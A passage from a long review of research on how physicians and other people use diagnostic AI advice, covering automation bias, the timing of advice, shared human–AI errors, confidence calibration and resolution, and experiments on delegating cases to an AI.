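Across correct and incorrect advice, the novices were right 72.1% of the time, less often than without the AI. That figure reflects the AI's 50% error rate, so Jussupow and colleagues estimated what would happen with an AI that really was right 90% of the time.

If the AI gives correct advice for 90 of 100 patients and wrong advice for the other 10, the novices would correctly diagnose about 81.4 of the 90 (90.5%) and about 5.5 of the 10 (54.5%). That makes 86.9 correct diagnoses, about ten more than the 76.6 they would make without the AI.

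The AI alone would get 90 of 100 patients right. The novices would correct 5.5 of its 10 mistakes, but would also get 8.6 patients wrong for whom it had given the right answer. They would therefore do better to accept all of its advice. Jussupow and colleagues argue that physicians and AI together are better than automation alone, but their results don't support this for accuracy, at least for novices with an AI this accurate.

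By the same figures, the AI's advice would make the novices less accurate if it were correct less than about 61% of the time. If p is the share of correct advice, the novices' accuracy is 90.5p + 54.5(1 − p), which equals their unaided 76.6% when p is (76.6 − 54.5) / (90.5 − 54.5), or about 0.61. The novices would do better than the AI alone as long as its accuracy was below about 85%.

With advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the radiologists' accuracy would be 81.7%, slightly below their unaided 83.3%. The group had only 12 people, so one different answer moves each percentage by about 8 points. The gap therefore doesn't show that AI advice harms radiologists, though there is also no sign that it helped them.

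All these figures assume that the novices would keep accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates, which is unlikely. Each of them saw only two pieces of advice, too few to notice that the AI was worse than promised. Someone who used an AI every day that was right 61% of the time would soon trust it less. People who use a very accurate AI may instead become less vigilant.

Real AI mistakes are also likely to occur on difficult scans, whereas the researchers put theirs on clear ones, where a second look was most useful. For both reasons, 86.9% may well be too optimistic. However, a physician who works with one system for years can learn which mistakes it tends to make, and the participants had no chance to do so.

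The break-even point also varies much between studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, so an AI would only have to be right about 26% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 to wrong feedback, which puts their break-even point at about 42%.

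### How far the patterns can be trusted

The wrong-advice trial had 44 novices, so the 54.5% is compatible with a true figure from about 40% to 68%. The evidence for the patterns is thinner, because only 44 trials in the main experiment involved disagreement, and the researchers divided these among the six forms of response in the table above. These trials show that physicians sometimes reason in each of these ways, but there are too few to establish how often they do or how accurate each way is.

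The coding is based on what people say, so it cannot distinguish a physician who silently rechecks a scan from one who ignores the AI. Much monitoring also depends on cues that people do not notice and so cannot report. Thinking aloud may also change the reasoning, since someone who has to explain a decision on camera might take more care over it.

Participants also had no way to get more information. Participant 20 wanted an expert's opinion, and in a hospital she could have asked for one or ordered a breathing test. Seeking more information is probably the best response for a physician who doubts both herself and the AI. Because she had to choose in the experiment, she counts as having given in to the AI. Jussupow and colleagues do not know whether participants like her wanted another opinion because they distrusted the AI or would have wanted one anyway.

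The 21 novices who saw the advice last showed all the same patterns except explaining away, though AI-based confirmation was less common than in the main group and ignoring the AI was more common. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the main group's in any of the three trials, but with so few people, a real difference could easily have been missed. Other experiments have tested the timing of advice more directly.

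### Experience and the kind of error

The AI also influenced the radiologists, but later in their reasoning. They formed their initial assessments from the scan and considered more alternative diagnoses than the novices did. They more often ignored correct advice they disagreed with. When the advice they disagreed with was wrong, they examined the data more than the novices did, but they also more often settled on a compromise that fit the AI's advice. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices' with either kind of advice. Jussupow and colleagues conclude that novices need training in reading the data, while experienced physicians need to make the effort to check both their own diagnosis and the AI's.

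There does not seem to be a direct replication of the study, but several later experiments tested how experience affects people's response to wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effect, in an experiment described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Many years of practice therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. The rating scale had more than two categories, so the accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

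A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), found that false AI findings did not sway very experienced readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Because the nine readers were split into three levels of experience, the difference may reflect the habits of a few individuals.

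Experienced physicians also change their decisions less often when the AI disagrees. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), which tested an AI for eye disease, reports that trainees changed 75.4% of their initial decisions after such disagreement and experts 42.6%. This is an advantage only if experts keep correct diagnoses and change wrong ones, and sometimes they do not. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after correct advice. Experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI had agreed with it. None of the five patterns covers this last case, because in the model people keep a diagnosis that the AI confirms.

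Novices can trust AI too little as well as too much. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) tested medical students and primary care physicians on ear infections, using a fake AI with a more realistic accuracy of 86%. The advice improved accuracy overall. Students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely both to accept wrong advice and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Their main problem was telling good advice from bad, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not have solved.

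*Do as AI say* (2021) tested how 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians responded to advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human colleague. Physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whichever source it was attributed to. Part of what Jussupow and colleagues observed may therefore reflect how physicians treat any second opinion, not just AI advice.

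### Later uses of the model

Partial agreement is common in treatment decisions, but a yes-or-no diagnosis leaves little room for it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Some clinicians ignored the AI in every decision, others relied on at least part of its advice every time, and a third group accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole.

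The remaining clinicians followed some parts of a recommendation and adjusted or delayed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. Participant 11's diagnosis of emphysema looks like an attempt to negotiate over a diagnosis that did not allow it. A compromise on fluids and drugs can be sensible, but it can also produce a treatment that neither the clinician nor the AI would have recommended. Sivaraman and colleagues could not tell whether the compromises were sensible, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients.

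Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, used the distinction between self-monitoring and system-monitoring to predict how explanations affect people. In their experiment, 4,302 people recruited online judged whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. People were more likely to correct a wrong first impression when the AI explained its recommendation, even if the recommendation was also wrong. Genc and colleagues had expected this because they thought a weak explanation would make people doubt the AI and then their own matching answer. If that is what happened, monitoring the system can prompt people to monitor themselves even when they and the AI agree on a wrong answer, an error that agreement normally hides. But the experiment compared people's answers and, unlike the think-aloud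 study, did not follow participants' reasoning.

Other information systems papers, including *Knowing (Not) to Know*, cite the original study for identifying which kinds of metacognition occur when people work with AI, and examine whether the AI's design can change them. Jussupow's 2024 conference abstract, *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making*, describes an experiment to test whether people who are better at metacognition benefit more from AI advice. In the experiment, 117 medical students and doctors made 150 diagnoses from CT scans and rated their confidence, both with and without AI support. She expected that people whose confidence tracked their accuracy well without the AI would make better decisions with it and rely on it more selectively, but the abstract gives no results.

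## Disagreement and timing as triggers for reflection

The physicians in Jussupow and colleagues' study mostly stopped thinking when the AI agreed with them, and weighed and rechecked when it disagreed. Abdel-Karim and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this contrast in *MIS Quarterly*. They had physicians diagnose X-rays with a machine-learning system, and studied their comments as they worked, their performance and their survey answers. They call the process machine-induced reflection, in which a machine's output prompts a person to examine her own reasoning.

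In their model, a physician compares the system's output with her own view and perceives either a conflict or an agreement. A conflict puts her in a more critical mode of thinking and an agreement in a shallower one, which affects how deeply she reflects. The conflict has this effect only if she perceives it, and some of Jussupow and colleagues' novices did not notice the advice at all.

Research on decision support systems has traditionally focused on efficiency. Abdel-Karim and colleagues are more interested in whether these systems make physicians more reflective, and so better at their jobs. On this view, a physician can benefit even from an alert she rightly rejects, because she had to work out why it was wrong.

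### Disagreement that changes nothing

People can also deal with a conflict between their judgement and the AI's by lowering their opinion of the AI. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a mock AI recommendation. They rated the recommendation more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues cite similar behaviour in teachers, who were reluctant to accept AI predictions that contradicted their beliefs about their students.

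Dismissing AI advice because it contradicts one's own judgment is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who is nearly certain of a diagnosis has some reason to doubt a system that disagrees with her. But the same reasoning lets her dismiss the system when she is certain and wrong, which is when she most needs a reason to reconsider.

How people respond to advice also depends on what they think of its source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some physicians read that the signal was an AI prediction, and others that it was a dipstick test, a common urine test. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. About a third of them largely ignored it. Those physicians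 used less technology in their clinics but practised and prescribed much like the others.

### Advice before or after a first diagnosis

An AI can only disagree with a physician who already has a view, so the timing of its advice may matter. Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* by having physicians think aloud while making diagnoses under three conditions: with AI advice given alongside the clinical information, with AI advice given after the physician's initial diagnosis, and with no advice.

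Physicians did best with late advice and worst with none, in both accuracy and calibration. Calibration here means how closely their average confidence matched their average accuracy. Those who received the advice late processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. One might have expected people who had already committed to an answer to defend it instead.

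Some of the benefit may come from the extra look physicians in the late condition had to take at the case to respond to the advice. That would still be a reason to give advice late, but a prompt to check one's work might achieve part of the same effect without an AI.

Early advice can replace the decision-maker's own first judgment. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes clinicians deciding whether to give patients fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. Most who agreed with the AI already had a plan and felt surer of it, and one said the match gave "a little reassurance". A few had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. As in AI-based confirmation, no conflict then arises to prompt reflection.

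Late advice, however, is easier to ignore. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The novices in Jussupow and colleagues' study also ignored the AI more often when they saw its advice last.

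The veterinary radiologists became less willing to follow any advice, whereas Yin and colleagues' physicians became better at choosing which advice to follow. This may be because the physicians could examine the AI's reasons, which gave them something to check besides their own answer. But the experiments also differed in many other ways.

Advice can also come too late to have much effect. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants judged under time pressure whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery, and the AI's recommendation appeared while they worked. In cases where the recommendation was wrong, participants gave 58 answers before it appeared and changed only 3 of them afterward. This protected them, since they kept 29 of their 31 correct early answers. Late recommendations that were right could have had just as little effect, and participants did remark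 that recommendations often arrived after they had made an initial decision. The participants who answered early may also have been the most confident, so the delay may not fully explain why they kept their answers.

Radiologists in another experiment were much easier to sway. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, in which Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI's rating of how suspicious each one looked. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own reading, they followed the false rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterward, they gave up a correct first reading for the false rating in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

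The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that timing hardly matters. The radiologists might have made some of the 65 errors without the AI, whereas they made all 61 of the others by abandoning a correct reading. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a first reading protects radiologists from wrong advice, but with only six readers, it can't rule the idea out either.

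AI advice that arrives after people have made a wrong judgment does not reliably lead them to correct it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made diagnoses before seeing the AI's suggestions. They then corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes, leaving more than half uncorrected, though the AI won't have been right every time. The physicians were substantially more accurate with the AI than without it, whether its input came during their reasoning or after it.

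Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that when advice comes late, the person's analysis and the AI's remain separate. The person has to reason backwards from the AI's finished answer to what might support it, while anchored by their own answer. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that late advice invites a direct comparison with what the doctor has already decided. Senior experts may take a contradiction at that point as a threat to their standing.

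Late advice may also slow clinicians down. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a trial in which clinicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when the AI gave a second opinion and 631 seconds when it went first. The difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but a later analysis of the clinicians who followed the protocol found a significant gap of 92 seconds.

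On balance, Yin and colleagues' result supports late advice as the default when there is time to consider it. Late advice would be a poor choice in an emergency, or for doctors who already dismiss the AI too often. Kokje and colleagues (2026) studied people deciding whether two photographs show the same face, and similarly concluded that no single way of presenting AI advice suits every use.

### How far advice should move a judgment

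Researchers often describe the influence of advice as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. For numerical estimates they can measure it as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 among pathology experts.

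Whether that is a bias is debatable. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be the best strategy once the time and effort of thinking are taken into account. For example, it is sensible to price a house by starting from what a similar house sold for and adjusting for the extra bedroom. An AI's estimate is informative in the same way. If it is about as accurate as the pathologist's own estimate and their errors are independent, she should move halfway toward it.

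More worryingly, the experts moved towards the AI's estimate both when this would improve their own and when it would make it worse. An average of 0.51 is fine if experts move a lot towards good advice and only a little towards bad advice, but these experts did not distinguish the two well enough to avoid harm. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure.

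### Automation bias and the loss of vigilance

Rosbach and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the over-reliance that the EU's AI Act warns about. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by overlooking something that the AI did not flag. Knowable Magazine gives the example of a radiologist who misses blood in the brain because the AI has not flagged it, and uses the term "automation complacency" only for such cases.

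An omission is harder to guard against because there may be no visible advice to disagree with. A false mark on a scan at least directs the radiologist to a spot she can examine. Without a mark, she has to keep searching on her own, and the AI may have made her less suspicious without her noticing.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. People usually blame technical limits for the disappointing results of older computer-aided detection software in mammography. Pesapane and colleagues suspect that radiologists' reactions also contributed, since some may have relied too much on the software's marks or second-guessed correct readings. If so, better software will solve only part of the problem.

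The more accurate an AI is, the less useful disagreement is as a warning that it is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 99%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 206 times, and the doctor is right in only 8 of those. After being wrong in nearly all of a few hundred disagreements, it would be natural for her to stop investigating them. Stopping would even be sensible if the goal is accuracy, since investigating would improve her decisions only if she were very good at spotting the 8.

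The radiologist Paul Yi, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, says that looking for rare errors in a stream of mostly correct AI decisions "requires a whole mental rewiring". Experiments have not tested this situation well, because the errors in them have not been rare. Pesapane and colleagues made 30% of the AI's ratings wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues did the same in the last 40 cases of their mammography experiment.

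Those experiments show how readers react to wrong suggestions that are fairly common. Readers who see one wrong suggestion in a hundred might do worse, because they have had longer to learn to trust the system. Researchers use so many errors because studying rare ones takes far more readings. Pesapane and colleagues had 180 wrong suggestions in each of their two conditions, and collecting that many from an AI with a 1% error rate would take 18,000 readings.

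### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

Disagreement can't expose an error that the person and the AI share. The earlier example of a doctor who is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an AI that is right in 90 shows that the number of shared errors matters a great deal.

| Cases in which both are wrong | Cases in which they disagree | Disagreements in which the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
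| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| 6 | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| 10 (complete overlap) | 10 | 0 |

The doctor and the AI are equally accurate in every row. As their errors overlap more, the doctor and the AI disagree less often, and the AI is wrong in a smaller share of their disagreements. A doctor who reflects only when she disagrees will therefore find fewer of the AI's mistakes, however carefully she reflects.

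People may prefer an AI whose errors overlap with their own. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI whose errors were human-like than with an equally accurate one whose errors were not. The AI with human-like errors probably seems more sensible, but it is less useful for catching people's mistakes.

People also read too much into agreement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as if they were statistically independent. The physicians studied by Huang and colleagues made a similar mistake when they saw the AI's prediction together with another signal that added nothing to it.

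Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has a disease. Her reading of the scan alone would justify odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and so would the AI's rating alone. If the two are independent, she should multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both respond to the same shadow on the scan, the AI's rating adds nothing and she should stay at 80%. Wrongly assuming independence would then make her overconfident.

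A conversational AI can create this overlap during the consultation. In the trial that The Brighter Side of News describes, the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second, although the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. Late advice therefore keeps its main advantage only if the AI reaches its answer without seeing the clinician's.

Ethicists disagree about when a diagnosis needs a second human opinion. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI give the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. *AI and XAI second opinion* argues that the answer depends on how common false confirmation is and how much harm it does, and that such errors seem extremely hard to detect. In the table, if errors are independent, calling another doctor only after a disagreement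 requires 26 human second opinions per 100 patients and leaves 2 shared errors unexamined. If errors overlap completely, it requires 10 and leaves 10 errors unexamined. Jongsma and Sand's rule requires 100 in either case, and still fails if the same scan misleads the other doctor too.

A less demanding rule would trigger reflection when the physician disagrees with the AI, or when she agrees but has doubts. This would catch errors she shares with the AI only if she tends to have doubts when she is wrong.

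## Knowing when one's own judgment is good enough

Knowing how often one is wrong overall is a different skill from doubting the particular judgments that are wrong, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches her average accuracy. Resolution, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well her confidence separates her correct answers from her wrong ones. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 100 patients and get 80 right.

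| | Stated confidence | Patients | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80% for every patient | 100 | 80 |
| Doctor B, when she feels sure | 95% | 60 | 58 |
| Doctor B, when she feels unsure | 75% | 40 | 22 |

Doctor A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because she is as confident when she is wrong as when she is right. Doctor B is overconfident, with an average confidence of 87%, but her resolution is good, because she is right about 97% of the patients she feels sure about and 55% of the others.

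A common measure of resolution is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Doctor A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and Doctor B scores 0.81.

Suppose both doctors now get an AI that is right about 80% of patients, including 80% of those Doctor B feels unsure about. If Doctor B hands over her 40 unsure cases, the AI gets 32 of them right instead of her 22, and her total rises from 80 to 90. Doctor A cannot tell which cases to hand over, so she can expect to stay at 80 however many she hands over. Deciding case by case whether to rely on an AI therefore requires resolution.

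Calibration is still useful. Doctor A knows she is right 80% of the time, so if the AI were right 90% of the time, she could tell that it should take every case. Calibration also helps a person decide which cases to give the AI. If the AI were right on only 65% of the cases Doctor B is unsure about, she would keep them because she believes she is right on 75% of them, and she would lose 4 correct diagnoses.

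People can be better at telling which of their answers are right than at estimating their total score. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had worked without AI underestimated their scores on a six-question test by almost one question, but their confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, at 0.75.

### Letting people choose what to delegate

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) use "metaknowledge" to mean the ability to assess one's own capabilities. They tested it with delegation rather than advice. A good rule for delegating is to keep the cases one is certain about and hand over the rest. Handing over a case that one would have got wrong cannot lower accuracy, however bad the AI is.

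In the first study, 449 people recruited online classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Each photograph came with ten possible labels, and each label came with 13 example pictures. Participants earned five cents for every correct answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. Those who could delegate to the AI knew its overall accuracy but got no feedback on individual images.

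| Who decided | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 146 | 87.0% |

When people could delegate to the AI, their accuracy rose by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and they remained less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI could delegate to people, its accuracy rose by 10 points. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so delegating helped even when the person was bad at the task.

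However, the delegation in this experiment was simulated. The people in the last group classified all 100 images, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. The AI gave each of its answers a score, which was its estimated chance of being right. If the score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the researchers used the person's answer instead. People who received only the low-scoring images might behave differently, because they could find the work more interesting, as Fügener and colleagues suggest, or tire of it.

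For the average participant working alone, the person, the AI or both were right on 89.9% of the images. Only the AI was right on 18.2%, and only the person on 12.9%. If participants had known exactly which images they would get wrong, they could have gained 18.2 points by delegating those images to the AI. They actually gained 2.4. The AI could have gained 12.9 points by delegating the images it would get wrong to people, and it gained 10.

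The AI's confidence score was well calibrated: it averaged 0.769, and the AI was right on 77 images. The score evidently also had good resolution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that confidence with good resolution also helps when an AI gives advice, because it shows which predictions to trust.

A later study with 299 people made the task harder by lowering the resolution of the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% but remained above the 48.1% that people scored alone. Delegating to people still raised the AI's accuracy by up to nine points and helped at almost any threshold.

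### Hard images and a sound rule

To see why people delegated badly, Fügener and colleagues compared how often people delegated each image with its difficulty, measured by the percentage of people working alone who classified it correctly. For the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people got right, the fitted line rises with difficulty, from about 2% delegation for images that everyone got right to about 18% for images that 70% got right. For the 41 harder images, the line is almost flat, so people delegated images that only 20% got right about as often as images that 70% got right.

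The second study, with 453 new participants, tested three explanations. People might not know a good rule for delegating, they might be unwilling to hand work over, or they might misjudge themselves. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as they liked, and another was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4. For the last group, the computer delegated those images automatically.

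| Condition | Participants | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which was not significant. Enforcing it added 2.7 points, which was just significant (p = 0.048). Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone. In all three groups, people delegated the images they felt less certain about, but among the harder images, their certainty did not reflect how difficult each image was.

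Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to delegate and tried to do it sensibly, but lacked metaknowledge, an accurate sense of their own abilities. They see this lack as a basic limit on how well people can work with AI, and one that people do not notice in themselves.

### Was metaknowledge missing?

Their own data suggest that people had a fair amount of it. In the free-choice group, accuracy on the images people kept rose steeply with certainty:

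| Stated certainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

If people had no metaknowledge, all four figures would be about the same. Some of the rise may come from differences between people, since those better at the task may also have been more certain in general. But that is unlikely to explain a 44-point gap.

The steep rise is compatible with the flat line for hard images. In the free-choice group, average certainty was about 3.9 for images that everyone got right, and about 2.8 for images that either 70% or 20% got right. People had some metaknowledge, though it was coarse. They could tell that an image was not easy, but not whether it was slightly hard or nearly impossible for them.

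The rule may partly explain the disappointing gain. It was to delegate images at certainty level 3, because people were right on 68% of these and the AI was right on 77% of images on average. But the AI was less accurate on the images that people found hard. The shares above imply that it was right on about 82% of the images that people got right and about 64% of those they got wrong.

The accuracy of the enforced-rule group supports the same conclusion. If its members were right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the third it took over. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some participants may have overstated their certainty to avoid automatic delegation, as Fügener and colleagues suspect. Even so, the AI may have been no better than people on many level 3 images, in which case delegating those images would not have helped.

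Errors that people felt certain about were still a serious problem. A person who keeps two thirds of the images and judges those with 87% accuracy makes about 9 mistakes per 100 images that the rule cannot catch, out of 22 or 23 in total. The comparison with the AI is also a little unfair, because people had only four levels to choose from while the AI's score could take any value between 0 and 1. A finer scale might have shown more self-knowledge, but it could not have removed the mistakes people felt certain about.

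At least some participants seemed reluctant to use the AI. In the free-choice group, a quarter of participants delegated at most one image in a hundred, although the average participant would have scored higher by delegating everything. Some may have enjoyed the task or overestimated their ability.

The image model, Google's Inception v3, is outdated. Today's systems are far better at recognising pictures, so the 77% and 87% don't indicate what people and AI would achieve together now. The more relevant finding is that people sense fairly well when a case is easy but are much worse at ranking the harder cases.

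### Information that helps people delegate

Fügener and colleagues tested whether feedback would correct these misjudgments in another 289 people, about half of whom saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. Those who got feedback delegated 12.4% of images, against 12.0% for those who did not, and were no better at judging how hard the difficult images were. The experiment took place during the pandemic, and accuracy was about 20 points lower than before. The researchers attribute this to careless participants, so attentive people might have learned more from the feedback.

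Feedback may work better when people also have information about the AI. In *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022) tested this by showing 560 people the AI's certainty score, the outcome of their decisions, both or neither. They report that showing both can improve joint performance and delegation.

In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) gave people information about the task as well as the AI. Their 240 participants each judged whether 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. They first chose which of the 12 to delegate to the AI, then classified all of them. Some participants could look up how income varied with each attribute, some could look up how the AI's accuracy varied, and some could see both.

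Information about incomes alone raised the joint accuracy of person and AI by 1.7 points, and information about the AI alone raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was significant. Both kinds of information together raised it by 7.2 points, which was significant (p = 0.003). This fits the logic of delegation, since a person needs to know both her own chance of being right and the AI's to compare them.

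People who saw both kinds of information delegated about 0.7 more cases out of 12 than the control group, a difference that was not significant. Even if delegation had corrected a wrong answer in every extra case, it would have added less than 6 percentage points, so at least part of the gain must have another source. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to better choices about what to delegate. But information about incomes can also help people classify the cases they keep, so the gain does not show that participants judged their own ability any better. Those who saw both kinds of information also reported a higher mental load than the control group.

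Decisions to delegate to an AI seem to depend less on general knowledge about AI than on beliefs about the particular system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed the AI would be correct, while AI literacy and a liking for effortful thinking had no reliable effect. Delegating more is an improvement only if that belief is accurate.

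### What physicians' confidence tells them

Many studies have found that physicians are overconfident, but most measured only calibration. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, measured resolution too. They gave 52 French physicians 60 written cases of acute headache, half of which contained at least one warning sign that calls for urgent investigation. Working without AI, the physicians decided whether each case was urgent and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

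The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident on average, so they were overconfident by about 9 points. All but six were overconfident to some degree. The typical physician was only 4 points more confident when right than when wrong.

Lakhlifi and colleagues also compared how well the physicians' confidence separated right from wrong answers with how well it could have, given their accuracy. On this measure, called metacognitive efficiency, a person whose confidence reflects all the information behind her decisions scores 1. The physicians scored about 0.6, which is typical of experiments on perception, so they have some insight into their own mistakes. It is unclear whether a 4-point difference in confidence is enough to make a doctor call a colleague, and Lakhlifi and colleagues raise the same doubt. They point out that high accuracy and a scale starting at 50% left little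 room for larger differences.

Their results on difficulty resemble those from the image experiments. About 87% of the physicians were right on the typical case with no warning sign or with two or more, but only 58% were right on the typical case with exactly one. Average confidence did not differ significantly between the three kinds of case. Physicians were also more confident when they missed an urgent case (84.2%) than when they raised a false alarm (81.7%), although a missed emergency is usually the more dangerous mistake.

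At the end, the physicians estimated how many cases they had got right overall. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that they underestimated their accuracy by almost 10 points, which would mean that the same people can be overconfident about single cases and underconfident about their overall accuracy. However, the reported figures are inconsistent, because the median estimate is 83.3%, above the median accuracy of 78.3%.

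Experience made no significant difference to resolution among these physicians, who were all past their residency, but it did in a study that included students. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, had 67 people diagnose photographs of skin conditions from three options, then say whether they would do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat the patient. In this study, resolution and the link between confidence and action are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

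| | Overconfidence (points) | Resolution | Link between confidence and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 14.8 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Residents | 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Dermatologists | 6.3 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The students' confidence gave almost no indication of which of their diagnoses were wrong. Residents and dermatologists did not differ significantly in accuracy, overconfidence or resolution. But the dermatologists' decisions followed their confidence much more closely, and they were more likely to do nothing when they felt sure. In Nelson and Narens' terms, the dermatologists monitored themselves about as well as the residents did but had better control.

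A close link between confidence and inaction is not always good, since a doctor who is certain of a melanoma should act at once. In 12% of the answers on melanomas, participants gave the wrong diagnosis and recommended doing nothing. Acting on confidence is dangerous in such cases because the confidence is misplaced. Confidence ought to work as it did in a study by Clayton and colleagues, cited by Helm and colleagues, in which pathologists with better resolution were more likely to ask for a second opinion on diagnoses they had got wrong.

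### Differences between people

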